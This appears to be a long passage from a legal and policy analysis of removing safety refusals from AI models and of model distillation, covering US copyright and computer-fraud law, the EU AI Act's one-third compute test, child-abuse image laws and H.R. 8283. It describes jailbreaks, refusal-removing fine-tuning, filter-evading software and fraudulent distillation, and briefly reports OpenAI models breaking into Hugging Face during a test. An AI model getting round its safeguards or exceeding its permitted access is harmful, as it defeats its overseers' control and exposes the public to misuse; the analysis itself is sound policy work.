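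These conclusions would also help the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Office was considering good-faith researchers and expressly said it wasn't approving the conduct. But its reasoning depends on whether the credentials worked, and a distiller's credentials also work.

**Harmful fine-tuning.** The Office discussed fine-tuning in a single paragraph and expected a section 1201 claim based on it to face "several challenges". It thought safety training was unlikely to be an effective access control, partly because Qi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that harmless training data could weaken refusals by accident. That reason is persuasive, because it means honest customers can disable the safeguard without noticing.

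A customer might also disguise harmful examples to get them past a platform's data screen. The case against that customer is somewhat stronger, because the fine-tuning job runs only if the data passes the screen. But the screen controls whether the platform performs a service, and the customer could already use the model without passing the screen.

**Editing downloaded weights.** *MDY* is the most useful precedent here, although the court ruled against the maker of the circumvention tool. It held that Warden controlled access to the sights and sounds of the live game, which players experienced while connected to Blizzard's servers, but not to the game's code. Players had the code on their own hard drives and could read it without encountering Warden.

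Someone who has downloaded Llama is in the same position with its weights. They can open the file, copy it and inspect every number. The model's refusals don't prevent this, because they affect only the text it produces when it runs. Meta asks people to accept its licence before they download Llama from its official pages, but editing the weights afterwards doesn't defeat that check, whether the person passed it or got the file elsewhere.

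**Breaking encryption.** Suppose a company ships a small model inside a phone app with the weights encrypted, and a user works out how to decrypt them. The statute expressly names decryption, and no one can use the file without a key. It remains uncertain whether the file contains a copyrighted work. If courts decide that weights have no copyright, the user could rely on the reasoning in Google's case against SerpApi. That defence would be weaker if the encrypted package also contained ordinary software, which copyright does protect.

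Section 1201 best fits the act of decrypting a model, which does not change how often the model refuses. The section barely fits the acts that remove trained refusals.

The distillation campaign that OpenAI described in September 2026 is harder to classify. It reportedly involved bypassing encryption, which seems more like circumvention than a jailbreak does. But if the distillers were seeking the model's hidden reasoning, that reasoning may not be a copyrighted work, because a machine wrote it.

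### The research exemption and the current proceeding

To get an exemption, people have to show that section 1201 is hurting, or is likely to hurt, their ability to use works in ways that don't infringe copyright. The Office accepted that AI trustworthiness research was valuable and probably noninfringing, but it found that the obstacles researchers described came from the providers' control of their own systems. Even with an exemption, OpenAI or Baidu could still close a researcher's account. The researchers also gave no specific example of a project abandoned because of section 1201.

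The Office worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that similar conduct outside it was illegal. NTIA supported the exemption and gave more weight than the Office did to researchers' statements that the law discouraged them. It also asked the Office to read the existing exemption for security research as covering some work on biased or discriminatory outputs. The Office declined, partly because that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's permission, which outside testers of a closed model often lack. The Librarian followed the Register's recommendations in the final rule, which the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) published that October.

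Researchers therefore lost the petition but gained an official opinion in their favour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to clarify the law, welcomed the opinion and suggested that researchers could now cite the Office's reasoning if threatened under section 1201. It also stressed that an opinion isn't a safe harbour, and that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. A court could disagree with the Office, which repeatedly limited its findings to the evidence before it.

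The U.S. Copyright Office began its next review in June 2026. It received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and said in an October 28 notice that it intended to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Renewal is easy when nobody objects, and Weinberg reported in *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* that his request to keep an exemption for using other companies' materials in 3D printers had met no opposition.

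The October notice grouped the contested and new proposals into ten classes. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions six: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair, and two on video games. None of the six is about testing AI models or removing their safeguards, but Gayed doesn't mention the other four. He also reports that the Office plans to renew the exemption for good-faith security research. Another exemption it plans to renew already lets researchers at nonprofit institutions get past locks to compile AI training data, within limits.

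Supporters of the proposed exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. The renewed exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies whether or not copyright is involved. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Providers used to argue that people lost their authorization by breaking a website's terms, but *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made that argument much harder.

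Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. Under its ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, not by using permitted parts for a bad purpose. The Court described this as a "gates-up-or-down" test, and worried that a broader reading would criminalise millions of ordinary people who break their employers' computer rules.

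The gate is probably up for a paying customer who sends a jailbreak prompt, because the customer is allowed to send prompts to the model and an improper purpose doesn't change that. A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples is likewise using a service they are allowed to use. But the Court left open whether a gate has to be technical or could be a contract or policy. If a contract clause can be a gate, a provider might argue that its ban on circumventing safeguards puts part of the model off limits. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because it would bring back much of what the Court was trying to avoid.

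The Act also forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending it a program, code or information. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data. A provider could argue that harmful fine-tuning impairs the model's safeguards in this way. But fine-tuning is supposed to change the customer's private copy, and it does not affect other customers' models.

Opening a new account after a ban is riskier under this Act than under section 1201. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a site's terms isn't enough for liability, but that a company was liable for continuing to use Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The company had also switched IP addresses to evade a block. A banned user has received a similar message, and so has a company that opens accounts under false names because the provider has told it not to use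 the service. The banned user can reply that *Van Buren* changed the test and that anyone may sign up. That reply is less convincing if sign-up includes an identity check and the user lied to pass it.

The Act doesn't apply to people who edit downloaded weights on their own computers, because they aren't accessing anyone else's machine. The same is true of the user who decrypts the model on their own phone. But the Act plainly covers breaking into a company's server to copy its weights, whether or not the weights are encrypted or protected by copyright.

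Companies can sue under the Act, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. In January 2025, a federal judge in Delaware threw out a jury's verdict against Booking.com because Ryanair hadn't proved that much. *Van Buren* suggests that the loss has to come from technological harm, such as the cost of repairing a system. A provider that spends weeks tracing fraudulent accounts could probably reach the threshold. It would have more trouble counting sales lost to a competitor's distilled model.

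Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that existing protections for researchers mostly don't cover testing a model for discrimination, inaccuracy or other problems unrelated to security. But the department has said it is exploring protections for people who report flaws in AI systems.

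### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people under both statutes in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen API keys, the codes that customers' software uses to identify itself, from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, and had built software that let other people use the keys to make images with OpenAI's DALL-E model. The software was allegedly also meant to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts that might trigger its content filter.

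Microsoft sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201, federal racketeering and trademark law, and Virginia law. The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Courts grant orders like these on a first look at the evidence, and in this case they did so before the defendants had offered any defence. The orders therefore don't establish that getting around a content filter violates either law. Microsoft also didn't need to prove that to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If the defendants used stolen keys, they had no permission to use the service at all, and would have been just as liable for making harmless images.

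The section 1201 claim is less straightforward. The Copyright Office considers API keys access controls, but the stolen keys were valid, and most district courts don't treat using someone else's valid credentials as circumvention. Microsoft could cite the software's attempts to interfere with the filter, but it would then have to identify the copyrighted work the filter kept people from accessing.

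### EU law

EU copyright law also protects technological measures, though its main rule depends on what they prevent. The 2001 Copyright Directive covers measures designed to prevent acts that a work's copyright owner hasn't authorised. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice added that the protection must be proportionate and extends only to measures aimed at acts that need the owner's permission, such as copying. A model's refusal to discuss poisons doesn't prevent any such act, but its refusal to reproduce song lyrics might have a better claim to protection, as it might under section 1201(b).

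Computer programs have a separate, narrower rule. The Software Directive requires EU countries to act against people who distribute, or hold for commercial purposes, tools whose "sole intended purpose" is to help users remove or get around a program's technical protection. It does not ban circumvention itself. If a court treated a model as a computer program, its maker would therefore have a weaker claim against the person who removed the refusals than against the person who supplied the tool. The maker would still have to persuade the court that refusals protect the program rather than limit what it writes.

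The EU's rules on computer access come closer to the outcome in *Van Buren*. A 2013 directive requires member states to make it a crime to access an information system intentionally and without right by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. According to its preamble, the directive doesn't require criminal liability where access is unauthorised only because it breaches terms of service. Individual countries may go further. Under the directive's minimum standard, stealing an API key or breaking into a server to copy weights would probably be a crime, while sending a jailbreak prompt from one's own account would not.

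## Statutes and regulations on modified and distilled models

Lawmakers wrote the rules on technical locks and computer access long before anyone could download a language model. Newer statutes deal with AI models directly, including who is responsible when one company changes a model that another company made. Under these statutes, responsibility depends mostly on how much computing power the second company used, what it wanted the model for, or how it obtained its training data, and very rarely on whether the model still refuses any requests.

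### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

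The Act doesn't spell out when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, so the European Commission (2025) set out a test in guidelines that July. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change makes a significant difference to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes this as the core test. Because such a difference is hard to measure, the Commission added an indicative figure:

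C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

C is the number of operations used in training. A modifier who can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's figure uses a fixed threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the test applies to outsiders, not to the maker's own later training. A modifier who passes the threshold has duties only for the change, such as documenting the new training data.

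Removing refusals doesn't come close to a third. Take Llama 3.3, the model whose refusals the *Financial Times* removed in under ten minutes. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so C is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the whole model involves the same N, so a modifier would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A hundred harmful examples of 500 tokens each come to 50,000 tokens. The modifier would have to run through them a hundred million times.

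Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3 was much more expensive, at about 2,200 hours of processor time. Suppose each processor performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause, which is roughly the peak speed of a common data-centre chip. The edit then took

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ operations,

about 420 times less than the higher fixed threshold and still four times less than the lower one. By this measure, a European security firm that trains away Kimi K2's refusals doesn't become a provider, and neither does someone who uploads an "unrestricted" GLM-5.3.

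A regulator could try to treat a modifier as a provider even below the one-third compute threshold. The core test mentions systemic risk, and a model that will build a working exploit for anyone who asks is arguably riskier than one that usually declines. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the European Commission assesses significant change case by case and only presumes it above one third. But the Commission's *General FAQ* reads more like a fixed rule. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier who relied on that sentence would have a good complaint if the Commission then applied a different test.

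The Commission had a sensible reason for choosing a compute threshold. Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that those who make small changes shouldn't bear every obligation. A business can also calculate its compute before it starts, whereas under a test based on behaviour it would have to evaluate the finished model to find out whether the law applied. But the amount of compute used to modify a model is almost no guide to whether its safeguards remain. A company could pass the threshold by using a large amount of compute to teach a model Finnish, while removing its refusals takes very little. Slaughter and May report that few modifications are likely to meet the threshold at present, though more may later.

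### European rules that don't depend on compute

The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly aims to simplify the rules and reduce overlap with other regulation. The Omnibus became applicable on July 27, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The one-third figure is in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarizes a 2026 Commission FAQ as relating a modifier's obligations to the level of modification and to operational control over the resulting system.

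A company can also become a provider without changing the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that if the maker has explicitly excluded use in the EU, whoever builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. Meta's policy for Llama 4 withholds its licence for multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, so this rule could affect anyone who sells products in the EU that contain one of those models.

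Separate provisions cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Someone who substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes over the provider's duties, no matter how little computing the change took. If the system's original assessment relied on a safeguard, removing that safeguard could well count as a substantial modification. But the omnibus postponed most of the high-risk obligations to December 2027. A chatbot that explains malware to analysts also probably isn't high-risk.

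The Act also gives makers a reason not to forbid the removal of safeguards. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the exemption requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission's guidelines allow proportionate, safety-related limits on dangerous uses, but a ban on removing safety measures restricts modification, so a maker that imposes one might lose the exemption.

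### What the original maker has to anticipate

Even if the modifier isn't responsible for a small change, the maker may have had to plan for it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show compliance with the Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Companies that sign agree to adopt safety measures robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. They also agree to take into account how they release the model, and to consider how vulnerable its guardrails are to removal when they assess its risks.

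That is hard for a company that publishes weights, because most defences against further training have failed against patient attackers. The company can more realistically try to show that the model's risks would be tolerable even without its refusals, as OpenAI tried to do by attacking gpt-oss before release.

Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. According to CADE, the AI Office, which supervises those models, has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify, and reserves its formal powers for cases where voluntary compliance fails.

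### Laws aimed at a model's purpose or its output

Some criminal laws apply to a model based on its purpose, regardless of who made the original model. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers any program or electronic information "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. A small adapter file trained on abuse images would be covered, even if the base model was an ordinary one from a reputable company. Possessing the file is enough, so prosecutors don't need to find any images it produced.

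The words "made or adapted for" exclude most refusal removal. Someone who strips every refusal from an image model may have made it able to produce abuse images without adapting it for that purpose. A prosecutor would look for evidence of purpose in the training data, the file's name and how the uploader advertised it. The offence covers only images, so it wouldn't apply to the altered Gemma 3 that wrote stories about child abuse for the *Financial Times*.

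In Britain, producing an abuse image is a crime even when a developer does it to check that a safeguard works, so the same legislation lets ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection groups to run such tests.

Texas has a narrower rule. Since January 2026, it has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the *sole* intent of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Anyone who could show another, legitimate purpose would have a defence that is less readily available under the British wording.

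Other laws cover AI-generated images but not the models that make them. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can use the Act to get a fake image taken down, but not the model that made it. A 2024 EU directive likewise requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise making sexually explicit deepfakes of people and sharing them publicly without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

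In the EU's negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the member states' governments both wanted to ban AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and their May 2026 agreement included a ban. Parliament's position that March, which tied legality to safeguards more directly than most other proposals do, would have exempted systems with effective safety measures against generating such material. Under a rule like that, removing an image system's safeguard could make the system unlawful, regardless of how much computing power the removal took.

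### California's SB 1047 and what came after it

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required a model's original developer to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack, from the model or its derivatives, including modified copies. It would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations.

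The bill assigned responsibility according to the scale of the fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations counted as a derivative, and the original developer remained responsible for it. Someone who used at least that much, at a cost of more than $10 million, took on a developer's duties for the new model. The edit of GLM-5.3 was several thousand times below the compute threshold. The original developer would thus have remained responsible for refusal removal. Under the EU's one-third test, nobody is responsible for it unless the original developer's own duty to anticipate tampering applies.

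Critics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers can't predict or control everything others do with their models, and that the bill would discourage open releases. Supporters could reply that it asked only for reasonable care, and that by 2024 the removal of refusals was clearly foreseeable. Both arguments have merit. If a developer knows that refusals won't last, a duty of care over derivatives in practice forbids publishing weights that are too dangerous without them, which was probably what worried open-weight developers. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, objecting that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

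A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and relies on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law imposes no general duty of care over derivatives. It counts later fine-tuning, along with the original training, towards the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model, so a customer who fine-tunes a very large model could arguably become a frontier developer. The heaviest obligations apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

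The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distillation. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's training cost more than $5 million, regardless of whether the distiller had permission or the distilled model refused any requests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

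### H.R. 8283 and "model extraction attacks"

In Washington the debate about distillation has been about theft by foreign companies. The main proposal is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on April 15. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

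- circumvent technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breach terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to train or improve another model.

Under the bill, distillation is not an attack if it complies with the model owner's terms or the owner has expressly authorised it. The bill covers only closed models with American owners, so it wouldn't cover training a student model on gpt-oss-20b's answers or Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5. Investigators could infer a distiller's purpose from the pattern of queries, coordinated accounts, or timing that matched another model's development.

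The word "circumvents" is much broader here than in section 1201, the copyright rule on technical locks. It could cover getting around a purely contractual control, which under section 1201 would be at most a breach of contract.

The definition of an attack does not depend on whether the student model has safeguards. A company that trained a student through fraudulent accounts would have carried out an attack even if the student reliably refused harmful requests, while a company that had permission would not have, even if it left out every refusal.

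Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine which foreign "entities of concern" had carried out attacks and which had supplied the attackers with fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the attackers. A committee of agencies would then vote on whether to add certain companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which generally bars American firms from exporting to listed companies without a licence. The President could also choose to freeze a company's American assets. As worded, the bill seems to require the committee's vote only for attacks identified after the first assessment, so the campaigns alleged in 2026 could lead to frozen assets without requiring a vote on listing.

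The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on April 22, by a vote of 43 to 0 according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June, Huizenga tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. His proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), kept the definition of an attack but had the Commerce Department lead instead of the State Department.

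The measure still wasn't law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. On December 4, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-export bills to the defence package. Those bills would restrict processor sales, which is a different way of slowing Chinese developers.

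### White House action, the NIST bill and procurement bans

The day after the committee vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo, NSTM-4, about "industrial-scale" distillation by foreign actors. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo commits the administration to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold distillers accountable. The memo accepts that legitimate distillation is useful for making smaller models. It also warns that illicit distillation can let distillers strip out a model's safety protections, but it doesn't treat that removal as part of what makes the distillation illicit.

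The memo imposed no penalties. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, by mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developers to the Entity List over distillation.

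Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on that list but still built and released GLM-5.3. Listing may have slowed the company by limiting its access to American chips. But listing restricts what a company can buy from America and doesn't stop anyone from downloading the models it releases for free.

In October, two members of the House, Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from sharing among open models. Leaving that definition, the hardest question, to engineers may be wise, since a voluntary standard is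 easier to correct than a sanctions law.

Proposals on government purchasing would instead restrict models based on their origins. Zhou describes section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, along with "derivative models" made substantially from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar restricted Chinese models and software built on them from the whole federal government, with limited exceptions, including for security research.

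Section 1651 bars the Pentagon from buying certain models because of what they were derived from, even if the original developer allowed the modification. The security firm that fine-tuned Kimi K2 under Moonshot's generous licence therefore couldn't sell the result to the Pentagon, even if it had added safeguards instead of removing them. Inkling is a harder case, because the Pentagon would have to decide whether training partly on Kimi K2.5's output made it "substantially" derivative.

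| Measure | What brings a company or model within it | Do missing safeguards matter? |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Unauthorised extraction from a closed American model | No |
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Unauthorised, industrial-scale distillation by foreign actors | Only as a harm the memo mentions |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Whatever NIST defines as a distillation attack | NIST would decide |
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Substantial descent from a listed developer's model | No |

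### Objections and replies

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) supports H.R. 8283 but argues that its definition relies too much on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid a good deal of harmless conduct. The bill's text supports this worry, because an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person, from any country, who carries out an extraction attack. A Canadian university that breached Anthropic's usage policy by training a small document-sorting program on Claude's answers could therefore qualify, and Anthropic could widen or narrow the reach of an American sanctions law by changing that policy.

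The government would have to publicly list every attacker that its assessments identified from the past year, even if, as supporters can argue, the sanctions are discretionary and no president is likely to freeze a Canadian university's assets. Maldonado would limit the offence to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which fits the alleged Chinese campaigns well and excludes the university. A company that bought other people's conversations with Claude might fall outside her definition, but it might also fall outside the bill's, because the bill covers "querying" and the company would not have queried the model itself.

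Fedasiuk also distinguishes fraud from the technique of distillation. He argues that a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that trying to enforce one would protect two or three leading laboratories and hurt everyone else. He thinks the government already has the legal powers it needs. Maldonado considers existing laws probably inadequate, but she is discussing statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while he is discussing sanctions. The government can already add companies to the Entity List, so the bill would mainly add a compulsory investigation and a public list of names.

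The evidence is also a problem. The government would probably depend on reports from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the result, and the bill forbids it to publish their confidential information without permission. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence behind each listing. Just Security's article responds to this kind of concern by arguing that the required assessments would improve the record, which so far consists largely of companies' own disclosures and doesn't show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation. That is a fair argument for investigating, but it doesn't explain why a listed company shouldn't be able to see the case against it, so Maldonado's amendment seems worth making.

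American firms might suffer too. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and Just Security's article warns that freezing a laboratory's assets would raise hard questions for businesses that have built products on its openly licensed models. If the government froze the assets of Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K2, the security firm could face restrictions on dealing with Moonshot even though the firm had never distilled a model. The article recommends general licences and wind-down periods to reduce the effect.

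People also disagree about how much a crackdown on distillation would achieve. FDD Action (2026), which endorses H.R. 8283, argues that distillation lets China get around American controls on chips. Harrigan told Johnson that rivals can distil for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. Fedasiuk replies that Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own, so ending distillation would only slow them. Companies' own defences may matter more than any statute. Zhou reports that Anthropic's measures in October reduced the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99%, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. David Sacks, a prominent voice on AI policy in Washington, suggested that such defences reduce the need for immediate government intervention.

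Several supporters mention safety as a reason to act. Maldonado lists the loss of guardrails as one of three dangers of illicit distillation, and a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published jointly with the House's committee on China warns that anyone can cheaply strip GLM-5.3's safeguards. But the danger described in the report comes from open weights and would be the same if Z.ai had never queried Claude, so H.R. 8283 would do nothing to reduce it.

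Congress could add missing safeguards to the definition, but that would be easy to evade. A distiller could train a few refusals into the student before releasing it, and anyone who downloaded the weights could then remove the refusals. The change would also be awkward for the government, because the Defense Department has its own reasons to train around refusals. Maldonado notes that the department's 2026 strategy calls for models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military work, and that commercial models refuse up to 98% of some militarily relevant requests. She wants Congress to state explicitly that training around refusals in lawfully obtained models is different from theft.

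## Which changes to a model count as circumvention

Maldonado's request that Congress separate training around refusals from theft reflects a wider disagreement about the word "circumvention". People apply four different tests, often without saying which one they mean:

- Under the **effect** test, a change counts if the model afterwards answers requests that it used to decline.
- Under the **intent** test, it counts if the person who made the change wanted that result.
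- Under the **authority** test, it counts if the licensor did not allow it.
- Under the **purpose** test, it counts if the person wanted the changed model for doing harm.

### The case for each test

The best reason to judge a change to a model by its effect is that people hurt with the model's help are hurt just as badly if it lost its refusals by accident. A tester can also apply this standard without evidence of anyone's intent, by giving the model the same requests before and after the change and counting the refusals. The most awkward case is a shop that fine-tunes a chatbot on polite answers about late parcels and unknowingly weakens some of its refusals, which can happen even when the training data is harmless. The shop should repair the fault, but few people would say it had circumvented anything.

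Under the intent test, a change counts as circumvention only if the developer meant to remove a safeguard, so the shop did not circumvent anything. The test matches the ordinary meaning of the verb, because people rarely circumvent a barrier they haven't noticed, and developers can tell before they start training whether a change would count. Meta's policy for Llama 4 uses this test. R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American search company Perplexity trained to discuss subjects censored in China, is a problem for it. Perplexity openly meant to remove limits that DeepSeek had put into the model. If that is circumvention, the word no longer implies wrongdoing.

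Under the authority test, a fraudster who trains away the refusals of Meta's Muse Glimmer isn't circumventing anything, because the model's Apache licence permits the change. Permission doesn't make a change safe, either. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were running with reduced cyber refusals during OpenAI's own authorised test. Supporters of the authority test can still say that permission is the easiest thing for a user to check, because the answer is usually in a licence, and that developers can use it to invite outsiders to attack their models.

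The purpose test targets people who want to hurt someone and leaves novelists, hospitals and researchers alone, much as Britain's offence of adapting an image generator to make abuse images does. It is weakest when somebody removes all of a capable model's refusals and releases it to the public. The publisher may only want better fiction, but can be sure that some of the people who download the model want to do harm. A harmful purpose also can't be enough on its own for circumvention, since a fraudster who writes scam emails with an unmodified model has one too.

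### The tests applied to nine cases

In the table, "yes" means the case is circumvention under the test. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Here the testers train the model to stop refusing, rather than only writing jailbreak prompts.

| Case | Effect | Intent | Authority | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service fine-tune that weakens refusals by accident | Yes | No | No | No |
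| Hospital or security team reducing over-refusal | Yes | Yes | Depends on the licence | No |
| Red teaming with the developer's permission | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent red teaming | Yes | Yes | Often yes | No |
| R1 1776 | Yes | Yes | No, under its MIT licence | No |
| Starting from a base model without safety training | No | No | Usually no | Depends on the use |
| Training on another model's outputs | Not for the teacher, perhaps for the student | Usually no | Yes, if the terms forbid it | Usually no |
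| Publishing a general model with refusals removed | Yes | Yes | Depends on the licence | No |
| Building a model for crime by removing refusals | Yes | Yes | Depends on the licence | Yes |

If the licence is permissive, the four tests give the same result for the security team, the invited red team, Perplexity and the publisher of a general model. Each deliberately made a model refuse less, had permission and intended no harm. Most people would still treat these cases differently, so they must care about something the tests leave out, most likely how many refusals each one removed and how many people can get the resulting model.

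Combining the tests doesn't help much. Anthropic's usage policy requires both intent and a lack of authorisation, which sensibly exempts accidents and invited testers. But any rule that requires a lack of permission also exempts a criminal who starts from a permissively licensed model. A rule that requires a harmful purpose would cover that criminal, but it would exempt anyone who publishes a modified model without such a purpose.

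A base model has been trained on ordinary text but has had no safety training. Fine-tuning one to answer questions removes no safeguards, yet the result can behave much like a safety-trained model that has been stripped of them. "Circumvention" describes how a model was made, so it doesn't measure the danger, which depends on what the model does now.

People have also removed refusals from training data instead of from models. *What does abliteration actually cost* reports that in 2023 Eric Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, which he had fine-tuned on a dataset with the refusals removed. A distiller can filter a teacher's answers in the same way. This leaves the teacher unchanged, so it counts as circumvention under the effect test only if the student's starting model refused more than the student does. But the distiller chose to leave the refusals out, which makes the "usually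 no" under intent doubtful. Under the authority test, the distillation counts whenever the teacher's terms forbid it, even if the student reliably refuses harmful requests.

An independent red team may do the same work as an invited one, and only the authority test separates them. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that Moonshot opened an internal investigation after outside security researchers found that jailbreaks could get two Kimi models to give instructions for bioweapons. Those researchers used prompts and did not retrain the models, but a developer can learn just as much from outsiders who do retrain one. A test based only on permission would ignore the value of such findings.

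### R1 1776 and the argument about censorship

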